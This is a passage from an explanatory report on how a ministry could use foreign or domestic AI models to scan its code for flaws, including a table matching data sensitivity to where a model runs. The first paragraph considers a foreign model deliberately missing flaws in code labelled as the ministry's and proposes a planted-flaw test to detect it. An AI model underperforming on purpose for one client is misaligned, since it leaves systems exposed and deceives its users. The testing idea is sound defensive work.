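The worry is also smaller for finding flaws than for writing code. A missed flaw leaves the ministry no worse off than if it had not run the scan, unless it cancelled other checks because of the result, whereas a bad patch adds a new flaw. A cautious ministry could therefore have a Chinese model and a model from another country search the same code, and have an engineer review every patch before either model installs it. It could also plant the same known flaws in two copies of test code, one with the ministry's name and one without, and see whether the Chinese model misses more of them in one copy.

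### Which data should go where

A ministry could sort its data by how easily outsiders can find the flaws it reveals by other means, and by how long the information would stay useful to them. If it protects all its data as strictly as weapons software, it will scan its public website with a weaker tool than attackers use. It may hand over its most sensitive secrets if it treats everything as public code.

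| Data | Where to run the model |
|---|---|
| Public code, such as open-source components | The best model available, foreign or not |
| Private code behind public services, such as a login page | The best foreign model with zero data retention, or a good local one |
| Network maps, incident logs and lists of open flaws | The ministry's own machines, or a domestic operator |
| Weapons software and other secret code | The ministry's own machines, disconnected |

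Attackers can scan public code themselves, so the ministry has little reason to keep that code from a provider and gains most from using a strong model. It should send the published version of each component rather than its own copy. Otherwise, the provider would learn which components the ministry uses and which patches it has not installed.

Deciding where to scan private code behind a public service is hardest, because the choice depends on the chance of a leak, which zero data retention should reduce. The ministry can also limit the damage from a leak by scanning only as much code at a time as its engineers can repair in the next week or two. If it sent the code in nine batches and fixed the flaws in each within ten days, a one-time theft would expose about four or five open flaws instead of 36. An intruder who kept access would still collect the rest as each batch arrived.

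Network maps and incident logs can stay sensitive long after a flaw is fixed, so a slightly better analysis is rarely worth exposing them. During a serious attack, however, the intruder already knows what is in many of the logs, so a ministry without a good local model might reasonably send some of them to a foreign one after removing names and passwords.

Few outsiders can get the code for weapons software, so it matters relatively little that open models lag six or seven months behind. The army could use Large 4, another open-weight model or a disconnected foreign model, as long as its own cleared staff operate the machine and no disk leaves the building unchecked. People should also review the most important code, since any of these models may miss something.

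Findings need at least as much protection as the code they describe. A flaw in a public component belongs in the first row of the table, but a note saying that the ministry runs that component and has not patched it belongs in the third. The harm a leak would cause matters more than who owns the code. A private company's program that runs in 2,000 town halls, or Infosys's banking software, may deserve more protection than a ministry's meeting-room booking system.
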